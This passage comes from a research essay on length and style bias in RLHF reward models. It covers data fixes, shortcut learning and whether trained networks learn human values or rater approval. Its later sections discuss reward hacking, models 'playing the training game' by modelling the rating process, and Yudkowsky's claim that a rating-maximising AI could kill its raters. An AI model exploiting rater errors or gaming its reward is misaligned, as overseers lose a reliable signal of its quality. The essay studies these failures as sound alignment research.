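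Zhang and colleagues then kept all the data, trained the network to produce separate scores for quality and format, and used only the quality score afterwards. This also removed nearly all the format preference, and accuracy on the same questions was 72.8 percent. The earlier drop in accuracy therefore came from the missing data, and the reward model could judge those answers without relying on formatting.

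### Retraining on rewritten answers

A developer can write new pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses, instead of deleting existing pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response showed a given feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. Each new pair kept the original preferred response and labeled the rewritten one as rejected. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and continued training the reward models on the mixture.

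Disagreement with the majority of human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The increases are what a faithful fit would produce. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less. The new labels always counted against both features, so the models ended up favoring them less than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also call this overcorrection. Another limitation of the new pairs is that each rewritten response came from an already rejected answer. The pairs show that the feature can accompany a worse answer, but not how much it should count when two answers are equally good.

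*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) addresses this limitation with two sets of rewritten answers. In one set, GPT-4o-mini changed an answer's length and kept its content. In the other, it kept the length and made the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

The researchers used the first set to look for length bias. They had a reward model compare two responses, then changed one response's length and repeated the comparison. If more than half of these changes reversed the result, they classified the pair as biased. By this standard, 47.4 percent of 49,861 pairs were biased. They had selected only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure does not describe preference data in general. As with win counts, even a slight weight on length could cause many reversals.

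For each biased pair, the new training data reversed the original label once the lengths matched. Nobody checked whether the shorter response was now better. The second set added pairs in which an answer was labeled better than a degraded version of itself. There were about 412,000 new pairs in total.

Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on Chatbot Arena votes where users had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with those users 24.9 percent of the time, and the retrained one 49.3 percent. This is a large reduction in length bias, but the retrained model still did no better than guessing. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy went from 48.6 to 50.6 percent, where guessing gives 50. On the second version, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, it went from 25.0 to 27.6 percent, where guessing gives 25. Neither reward model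 showed much ability to judge quality on these tests.

The results for the policies are more favourable. Training against the new reward model cut the average response length from 2,048 to 1,118. In an automated comparison with Llama 2 7B, the win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 percent, or from 19.0 to 37.2 percent after adjusting for length. Shorter answers alone cannot explain the improvement, because a policy trained with the *ODIN* method wrote answers of similar length and won only 11.3 percent of the time. Perhaps the degraded answers trained the reward model to detect faults that matter in policy training but are rare in RewardBench.

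### From rewarding length to penalising it

Developers have spent several years removing length bias from their training data, and some recent reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judges by correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or expanded.

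An older reward model, built on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solution was short. It usually chose the correct solution when that solution was long, apparently because it was responding to the extra words. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

The paper attributes the reversal to data curated against verbosity. Three of the newer models support this, because they share the Skywork-Reward-V2 training process but start from different networks. The comparison with DeBERTa is less controlled, since that model differs from the others in size, design and data. Llama may also have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, and a good reward model should score them lower for those mistakes.

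A mild penalty for the long version would be reasonable. Few people want 477 words on a problem that takes 171, so the value concept itself may include a negative weight on length here, but length would not matter more than correctness.

The reversal also depends on the task. On the varied questions in RewardBench 2, one Skywork model's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer responses may be better on many of those questions, so the positive correlation does not contradict the mathematics result. But a developer who looked only at the overall correlation would see a remaining bias towards length and might correct it further, making the mathematics problem worse.

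*Reward Bias Substitution* found a similar problem with a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models and many prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations on AlpacaEval, and three of these were larger in size than before the correction.

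### Less weight on style, but no better at quality

An experiment on the Skywork data separates the two effects most clearly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) left every label unchanged and varied only how much each pair counted in training. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then chose weights to reduce the model's reliance on style and retrained it.

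RM-Bench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect response in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones.

| Accuracy on RM-Bench | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
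| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The equations used for the lawyers' choices can split these results into a part $L$ that goes with style and a part $Q$ that goes with correctness:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.876, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.424$$

For the original reward model, $Q$ was 0.150 and $L$ was 0.226, so style had the larger effect. After reweighting, $L$ fell to 0.085 while $Q$ barely changed, at 0.151. The reward model relied on style much less, but it was no better at recognising the correct answer. The slight fall in accuracy on the normal comparisons is consistent with this.

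These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench itself. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to choose them, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.0 percent. The weights also worked without being recalculated on a smaller and a larger model from the same Gemma family, and partly on a Llama model. It therefore seems to depend largely on the data which pairs teach a reward model to reward style, though the weaker result on Llama suggests the network may also matter. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data and the learning process together.

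Most of these results suggest that the data determines whether a model rewards or penalises length. They also fit a shortcut explanation, because a network that tends to learn easy features would stop using length once it no longer predicted the labels, and would learn to penalise length if shorter answers were labelled as better. But a tendency to reward long answers regardless of the data would not produce the reversals.

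The same results give little reason to expect that a reward model will learn the value concept once length is removed as a cue. Removing a cue adds no information about which answer is better, so a model that could not recognise a good answer before must guess or find another cue. On WebGPT and AlpacaEval, the two interventions that added evidence about content, the off-topic pairs and the degraded answers, led to shorter responses that the judges liked no less than the standard policy's. On RLCD, however, the off-topic pairs led to longer responses that the judges liked less.

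*Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example from policy training, where it applied a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs at each setting. The paper measured confidence by asking the policy factual questions from TriviaQA and having it state the probability that its answer was right.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
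| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, while its stated confidence rose by only 4. The paper's explanation, that pressure moved from length to confidence, may account for the rise in confidence, since shorter responses leave less room for hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

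It is unclear why the model was wrong more often. The multiple-choice results suggest that it had not lost its general knowledge, and a TriviaQA answer needs only a few words, so the penalty should not have cut anything necessary. At the strongest penalty, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 29 to 52 percent, which suggests that the four runs differed considerably. At the weaker penalty, the interval includes the 56 percent accuracy measured without a penalty.

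The paper also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough about the policy's other behavior to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another behavior.

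## Is length learned because it is easier to learn than quality?

Changing the preference labels changes a reward model's length bias, but the way the model learns may also contribute. When length and quality both predict the raters' choices, a network could rely on length because it learns length sooner under gradient descent. The best evidence for this effect comes from small artificial datasets and image classifiers, and a few recent measurements are relevant to whether it occurs in reward models.

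### Why networks settle on simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. A simple feature was a number usually positive for one label and negative for the other. A complex feature was a number whose range had seven bands, with the label alternating from band to band.

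In one dataset, the simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time and each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples, so they could learn the bands. Networks trained with the simple feature as well reached only about 95 percent. Shuffling the simple feature's values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference. These networks scored 98 percent or more on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples where the simple feature predicted the wrong label instead of learning the bands.

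Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. One feature predicted the label 90 percent of the time. The shortcut predicted it 85 percent of the time but had 64 times as much influence on the input's values. Even an ideal classifier would sometimes use the shortcut, so they counted only reliance beyond the ideal classifier's as bias. The networks showed a clear bias toward the shortcut, and deeper networks showed more.

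The training loss suggests how this happens. If $m$ is the preferred response's lead in score, the push to increase that lead is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = 1 - \sigma(m)$$

The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a lead of 2 points and 0.018 at a lead of 4. Every feature is learned through this same push, so if a simple feature quickly gives most pairs a large lead in the right direction, little push remains for learning anything else.

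*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network can favor a shortcut because it is easier to learn than the true rule. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input matches the label in nearly every example. The network's weight on the third input grows exponentially at first. This produces large margins, which slow further learning. The true rule remains suppressed even after the network has seen enough examples to learn it had the third input been absent. Accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the third input matches the label and zero on the exceptions.

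The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions are a fixed share of the data, the network eventually also learns the true rule, without forgetting the shortcut.

Length in preference data is a much weaker shortcut. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response is wrong for 44.3 percent of pairs. A reward model fitted to those choices using only which response was longer would score the longer one 0.229 higher. The push would then be 0.443 on pairs it got right and 0.557 on pairs it got wrong, averaging 0.49. Almost all of the initial push of 0.5 would remain available for learning quality. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that networks learned shortcuts more easily when the shortcuts correlated more strongly with the true label.

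Length could still have an advantage if training ends early. Developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so a feature that takes longer to learn may never have much influence.

### Confidence on individual pairs

To see what reward models learned from each pair, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data. After each pass, they recorded the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, which they called the model's confidence. They left out the first pass because it was noisy, and calculated the mean and variance of each pair's confidence over the other four.

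For most pairs, the reward models' confidence averaged near zero and hardly changed between passes. Even after training on these pairs several times, the models had learned little about which response raters preferred.

Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by mean confidence and calculated how often the rater's preferred response in each group was the longer one. This share rose steadily with confidence. When a reward model strongly favoured one response, that response was usually longer, whether or not the rater had chosen it. Most confident mistakes therefore came from following length. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, and the researchers suggest that the reward models may over-rely on a small set of easy pairs in which length correctly predicts the rater's choice.

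A faithful fit could produce the same pattern if the reward model detected only length. The model's confidence would be near zero for responses of similar length and high when the preferred response was much longer. It would be confidently wrong only when the rater preferred a much shorter response.

The number of confident mistakes could distinguish a faithful fit from over-reliance. When a well-fitted reward model scores one response 2 points higher than another, raters should choose that response 88 percent of the time. If they chose the other response more than 12 percent of the time, the model would be overconfident. Singhal and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their analysis also cannot show whether the models learned length before quality, because it leaves out the first pass.

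They also retrained the reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of each dataset. If a few easy pairs had caused the length bias, removing them should have greatly reduced it.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
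| Accuracy, low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The correlation with length fell substantially only on Stack, where accuracy also fell the most. On WebGPT, the reward model learned nearly as strong a correlation with length from the remaining pairs. Singhal and colleagues propose that strong length bias develops when reward models cannot learn clear features from most of the data. This explanation depends more on how hard quality is to detect than on how easy length is to learn.

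### Whether a usable concept of quality was available

Singhal and colleagues added off-topic pairs to their data. On WebGPT, the reward model's confidence was clearly higher on these pairs than on ordinary ones, which indicates that it could readily detect whether a response fitted its prompt. That ability helps little with ordinary pairs, in which both responses usually address the question.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured how much information a small language model, T5-base, could use to predict people's preferences between Reddit comments. On their scale, a prediction no better than a coin toss scores 0 bits, and a certain, correct one scores 1 bit. The difference in length alone provided 0.066 bits, and the full text provided 0.117. If the model were equally sure about every pair, these amounts would correspond to accuracies of about 65 and 70 percent.

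They also repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other. This left 0.031 bits of information, equivalent to about 60 percent accuracy. T5-base could therefore use something besides length, but length alone provided more than half as much information as the full text. A reward model with so little other information would depend heavily on length even without an inductive bias towards it.

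*DynaCF* provides evidence that ordinary training can leave a better signal partly unused. During training, its method compares each preferred response with versions edited to change the formatting, wording or tone but keep the main content. If an edit greatly changes or reverses the response's lead over the rejected one, the pair counts less in that training step, but its preference label stays the same.

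The table shows RM-Bench results for reward models built on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. The last two columns give the same split into style and correctness, in percentage points, as for the reweighted Skywork data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, standard training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| 4 billion, with DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 20.6 | 20.6 |
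| 8 billion, standard training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| 8 billion, with DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 18.0 | 22.4 |

Reweighting the Skywork data had reduced reliance on style without improving recognition of correct answers. With DynaCF, the smaller model improved on both. Its accuracy also rose by nearly four points on the normal comparisons, where the two responses have the same style. The network could therefore have learned to judge correctness better from its labels than it did under standard training.

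The improvement depended on which pairs were given less weight. Weights based on measurements made before training lowered overall accuracy from 69.0 to 66.4 percent, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1 percent. The paper concludes that reliance on surface features develops during training, so earlier measurements can identify the wrong pairs. This is some of the best evidence that the training process itself contributes to the bias, although the benchmark does not separate length from formatting.

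### Removing the length direction

*One Bias After Another* looks for length inside trained reward models. The method takes pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one verbose, and records the network's activations just before it calculates the score. Subtracting the average for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones gives a direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\mathbf{p}$. The method then removes the part of each response's activations, $\mathbf{h}$, that lies along this direction:

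$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In a reward model whose final score is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the score changes by

$$-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$$

The first factor is how strongly the network represents the response as verbose, and the second is how much that representation raises the score. If the second factor is negative, the reward model penalises verbosity, and removing the direction cancels the penalty. The same operation can therefore correct a bias for or against verbosity without retraining.

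The table shows how often each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
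| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The four newer models had penalised verbose solutions. After the length direction was removed, all four chose the verbose correct solution more often, though the gain for Skywork's Llama model could be due to chance. Their accuracy with concise solutions hardly changed, so most of what they used to judge correctness must lie outside that direction.

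DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, so it showed no other way of recognising correct answers once length was removed as a cue. This supports the view that the older model relied on length because it could not detect correctness.

The separation also held on other kinds of questions, where average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. Removing a length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

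These results do not show which feature the models learned first, or whether either existed before preference training. The direction may represent more than length, because the verbose solutions had extra explanation. Correctness in mathematics is also much narrower than the value concept, which includes whether the explanation suits the person who asked.

Agreement with the user was harder to separate from useful judgment. When the researchers removed a direction for agreement from Skywork's Qwen 8B model, its agreement with users' wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent on one set of questions. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, agreement also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. So separating length from correctness doesn't guarantee that other biases can be separated from quality.

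### Random errors and shared errors

A network's ability to learn quality also depends on the kind of mistakes its raters make. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) showed that image classifiers can learn even when wrong labels greatly outnumber right ones. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits exceeded 90 percent test accuracy after training on 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one.

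Learning is possible because random errors are spread across all the wrong answers. With ten digits and twenty random labels for each correct one, two of the twenty will be right by chance on average. The right digit then gets three of the 21 labels, and each wrong digit gets two. Because the right digit is still the most common label, a network with enough examples can learn it.

If the twenty extra labels instead marked every 7 as a 1, the most common label for a 7 would be 1. More examples would then make the network assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

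Because a preference label has only two options, random errors cancel out only if the better response wins more than half the time. Suppose raters always recognise the better response but record the wrong choice 30 percent of the time. The better response still wins 70 percent of comparisons, and a reward model that can detect quality will learn to favour it without giving any weight to length. But adding more labels does not cancel out a preference for length that raters share.

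Random labeling errors can still make length bias worse when data are limited. If raters' accuracy falls from 85 to 60 percent, a network needs roughly twelve times as many pairs to detect the same quality signal. A network without enough pairs to learn quality may have enough to learn an easier feature that correlates with quality, such as length.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model usually outperformed the small one. Larger versions of the stronger model also tended to agree less with the small model's mistakes, even though they were trained to match its labels.

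To measure the improvement, they used the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

A share of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The strong models often recovered a large share on standard language tasks, but typically only about a tenth when trained as reward models. In the reward-model experiments, the correct labels were human preference labels, so a strong model that recovered the whole gap would also have learned any length bias in them.

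A strong model is most likely to correct errors in its training labels when they are hard for it to predict. If it already represents the right answer and the errors follow no pattern it can detect, fitting the right answer is easier than memorising the errors. Length is visible in every response, so a consistent preference for longer responses is easy to predict, and a strong model would probably learn it.

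*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains these improvements mathematically for models that predict numbers, using squared error. If the functions the strong model can learn form a convex set that includes the true one, the strong model's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the squared disagreement between the two models. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the squared disagreement is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. The guaranteed improvement comes entirely from this disagreement, and a strong model that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly will reproduce all the supervisor's errors.

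### Larger networks trained on the same labels

Training networks of different sizes on the same labels is one of the clearest ways to separate the learner's effect from the data's. If two of these reward models learn different weights on length relative to quality, at least one of them does not faithfully fit the raters' preferences.

Comparing the two Qwen3 models in *DynaCF* comes close to this test because both were trained on the same preference data. With standard training, style had a larger effect on RM-Bench than correctness in the 4-billion-parameter model (25.0 versus 16.3 points), but the two effects were about equal in the 8-billion-parameter model (20.3 and 20.1 points).

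The labels alone cannot explain this difference. At least one of the models must have weighted style against correctness differently from the raters, and the smaller one may have used style because it was worse at recognising correct answers. But the smaller model could also read only 2,048 tokens of each example, while the larger one could read 4,096. Cutting off long responses might have made the smaller model worse at judging them.

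Two Skywork models in *One Bias After Another* share a training process but differ greatly in size. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length was 0.465 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.296 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also more accurate, at 85.4 percent versus 69.8 percent. These correlations do not measure length bias alone, because better answers may also tend to be longer.

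In mathematics, however, the larger model was no less affected by length, although it was better at recognising correct solutions. Making the correct solution verbose reduced the larger model's accuracy by 13.9 points and the smaller model's by 11.8.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced their 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy on one dataset rose only from 80 to 81.2 percent. They concluded that model size was not the main obstacle to learning from these labels, but they did not measure whether the larger model relied less on length.

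## If the labels were fitted faithfully, did the network still miss the value concept?

Some reward models probably give length more weight than their labels justify. But suppose that one fitted its raters exactly. It may then seem that the network did its job, and that its verbosity says nothing against attaching an AI's goals to human values. That argument has four steps:

1. Raters favour the longer of two equally good answers.
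2. The reward model gives length the same weight as they do.
3. The network therefore learned what the labels taught it.
4. So the case is no evidence against attaching a goal to the value concept.

Step 1 holds for some raters, such as Chatbot Arena's users, although part of their preference may be for useful content. But the paid judges who compared rewritten answers preferred the shorter ones. Step 2 is unsettled because few researchers have compared a reward model with the raters who labelled its data. Step 3 follows from the first two.

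Step 4 depends on which claim the case is meant to test. A faithful fit to biased raters doesn't support the claim that gradient descent avoids value concepts even when they fit the data best. But it is a counterexample to the claim that training on human ratings will produce a network that scores answers by their value, because the network predicted the ratings correctly and its scores still differ from the ones its developers wanted.

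### Learning the raters' mistakes

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The twentieth begins, "Human raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." A network that faithfully learns their feedback therefore learns a distorted description of what they want. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not the learner. A more capable learner would not avoid the problem, because the best explanation of people's answers includes their mistakes.

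To the extent that a preference for longer answers is an error, it is a very regular one and easy to describe, so reward models that learn it are a small example of what Yudkowsky describes. Long chatbot answers provide almost no evidence about his further claim that an AI that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth to explain the item. Wentworth points out that the second claim is about what would happen if an AI ended up optimising for ratings. It doesn't address whether training on ratings would produce such an AI.

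Wentworth expects that the network would still miss the value concept. He thinks a capable network will probably have a concept much like the human concept of happiness, and could learn it without any labels. He also expects it to learn to predict the process that produces the ratings. Whenever happiness and the ratings conflict during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training favours the ratings. The network then has a concept of what people want, but its behaviour is directed at its concept of the rating process. Wentworth thinks the result might be all right if training directed the network's behaviour at the concept of happiness instead.

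One of his everyday examples of how ratings go wrong is a day at a theme park, where queues may take up 95 percent of the day but only 30 percent of the memory of it. Someone who rates the day afterwards will overrate it, and a network trained on such ratings would learn to recommend days that people remember fondly.

### When more data favours the raters' errors

Wentworth's hopeful case in *Alignment By Default* depends on the labels being too noisy for the network to learn how people produced them. He expects most training objectives not to meet this condition, because even a little data would show that the labels differ from human values.

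The worked example gives a sense of how little. Raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 55.7 percent of the time. The value concept predicts an even split, while the rater-approval concept predicts 55.7 percent. The average advantage of the second prediction, in log-likelihood per pair, is

$$0.557\,\ln\frac{0.557}{0.5} + 0.443\,\ln\frac{0.443}{0.5} \approx 0.0065$$

After $n$ pairs, the labels favour the approval concept over the value concept by a factor of about $e^{0.0065n}$, which is about 1.9 after 100 pairs and 670 after 1,000. If an ideal learner initially considers the value concept a thousand times more probable, perhaps because it is simpler, the labels cancel that advantage after about 1,060 pairs. A millionfold advantage would take about 2,120 pairs to cancel, far fewer than the 19,600 in the WebGPT dataset.

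Halving a small bias roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it. If raters chose the longer response 51 percent of the time, the advantage per pair would be only 0.0002, and the thousandfold head start would last for about 34,500 pairs. A network can therefore have enough data to learn its raters' length bias but too little to learn their subtler mistakes.

These numbers are only a guide, because gradient descent isn't an ideal learner and few real pairs are equally good. The calculation also assumes that the network uses one concept or the other, when it could combine them. A reward model could judge quality with its concept of a good answer and add 0.229 points for each unit of length. Its score would then be attached to the value concept, with a small error added. This model would fit the raters' labels as well as a detailed model of their psychology would, so the fit doesn't reveal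 which of the two the network has learned.

### Why a small error might matter

Tyre mainly asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Some value would be lost where the model is wrong, but most might survive.

Wentworth replies that the danger in Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it) comes from generalisation, not approximation. He argues that a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere would be fine, but that human ratings differ greatly from what people want in many situations, and a powerful optimiser can reach those situations. Tyre objects that approximation alone can cause trouble. When he tried at 20 to maximise the number of pages he read per day, he predictably moved to lighter, faster books.

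Length can produce either kind of failure. A weight of 0.229 per unit is a slight error when responses differ by one unit. If the weight stays the same, a response 20 units longer gets a lead of 4.6 points, which implies that raters would choose it 99 percent of the time. No rater in the example expressed a preference that strong. Length can keep increasing far beyond the point where quality reaches its ceiling, so a policy that only maximised this score would eventually gain more by adding words than by improving the response.

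Commenters under the dialogue disagreed about how general this is. One cited a proof that, if a proxy equals the true value plus an independent error, selecting very strongly for the proxy can still yield very high true value. This happens when extreme values are more common for the true value than for the error. Another replied that the proof assumes too much by taking the proxy to include the true value everywhere. The length example satisfies that assumption but still fails, because its error can grow without limit and its quality cannot.

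In Zack Davis's fictional debate *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir argue over the same question. Simplicia cites experiments in which image classifiers learned despite massive label noise, and asks why biased ratings should mean death instead of slightly worse performance. Those experiments provide little reassurance about length bias, because raters share it and more labels don't cancel it out. Doomimir argues that rating errors push a network towards "playing the training game", which means modelling the process that gives the reward.

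Simplicia's better example is a network trained to play a video game. It was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level, and it kept running to the right when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure. He thinks developers will have to predict such failures once AI systems are powerful enough.

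The history of length bias partly supports both views. Developers found the bias by reading their systems' outputs, and different data reduced or even reversed it. But they found it only after training, and some corrections produced reward models that preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Length is also unusually easy to notice, and developers cannot correct an error in the same way if they share it with their raters.

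### Predicting a rater, or judging as one would

In the discussion under his dialogue, Davis summarises an older distinction from Paul Christiano's *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015) between two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would assign, and the other connects descriptions with videos roughly as a human brain does. They give the same labels to ordinary videos, but they could differ on a video that contains only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first system may answer "apple" because a person might take the money, while the second would not, because the video doesn't show an apple.

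According to Davis's summary, searching for the simplest computer program would tend to produce the system that predicts the person, while searching for a small circuit would tend to produce the one that judges as the person does. Simplicia's hope depends on getting the second kind of system. Davis thinks current language models look more like that kind, and that which kind a developer gets is a complicated empirical question.

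We can use length bias to distinguish a system that predicts the rater from one that judges answers as the rater would with enough time, but only if we know what caused the bias. If a rater who is paid per comparison picks the longer answer to save time, the first system will favour length and the second will not. But if the rater sincerely mistakes padding for thoroughness, both will favour length, and a system would have to judge better than the rater to avoid the mistake.

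*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for such mistakes by modelling what the rater believes. In its example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the feedback as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand did.

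In the formal version, a person cares about certain features of an AI's behaviour, and feature $\omega$ is worth $R_\omega$ per unit. The true value of a behaviour $\xi$ and the feedback on an observation $o$ are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is how much of the feature is really there and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how much the person believes is there. The method uses the feedback and the beliefs to work out the worth of each feature, then applies those figures to the real features.

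The two answers about exercise make the same three points. Suppose a rater values each useful point at 1, and counts three in the concise answer but mistakenly counts five in the padded one. So the rater scores the answers 3 and 5, and an ordinary reward model learns that padding is worth 2. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can work out that a point is worth 1 and give both answers a score of 3, without collecting better labels.

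The weakness of this approach is that the feedback alone does not reveal the rater's beliefs. A second rater might count three points in each answer but enjoy longer text, by an amount worth 2. The feedback would be identical, but the padded answer would be better for that person. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Their analysis assumes that developers know those beliefs, and they accept that nobody has even a full list of the features that people use. They suggest using large pretrained models to build approximate belief models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

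### Value, approval or length

Even a reward model that fits its raters' ordinary choices could be tracking the value concept with a small correction for length, the rater-approval concept, or, where it cannot judge quality, length itself. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) distinguishes value from approval, noting that longer responses are not necessarily better even if annotators prefer them. Unusual prompts are needed to tell whether a model tracks approval or length.

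The simplest test is a prompt that asks for a short answer. Raters who usually like length would presumably choose the short answer here, because the long one ignores the request. A reward model that tracked their approval would also score the short answer higher, while one that only rewarded length would still score the long answer higher.

| Pair of answers | Value concept | Rater approval | Length alone |
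|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, one short and one padded | Neither, or the short one | The padded one, slightly | The padded one |
| The same pair, after a request for one sentence | The short one | The short one | The padded one |
| Short and true, or long and false in a way that fools raters | The true one | The false one | The false one |

The first and last rows distinguish approval from value, but only if someone knows better than the raters whether the padding helps or which answer is true. Prompts that ask for detail are less useful because all three targets may then favour the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes ask for detail, so removing all correlation between length and score may be the wrong goal.

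Overall accuracy would differ little between a model of approval and a length rule. Suppose users ask for brevity in 2 percent of prompts, and raters then choose the short answer 90 percent of the time. On those prompts, a model of approval would match the raters' choices 90 percent of the time and a length rule 10 percent. Over the whole dataset, the length rule would be only 1.6 percentage points less accurate. The single weight on length that best fits the whole dataset would be 0.19, close to the 0.229 that fits the prompts without a request for brevity, so the length rule would also look nearly faithful on average.

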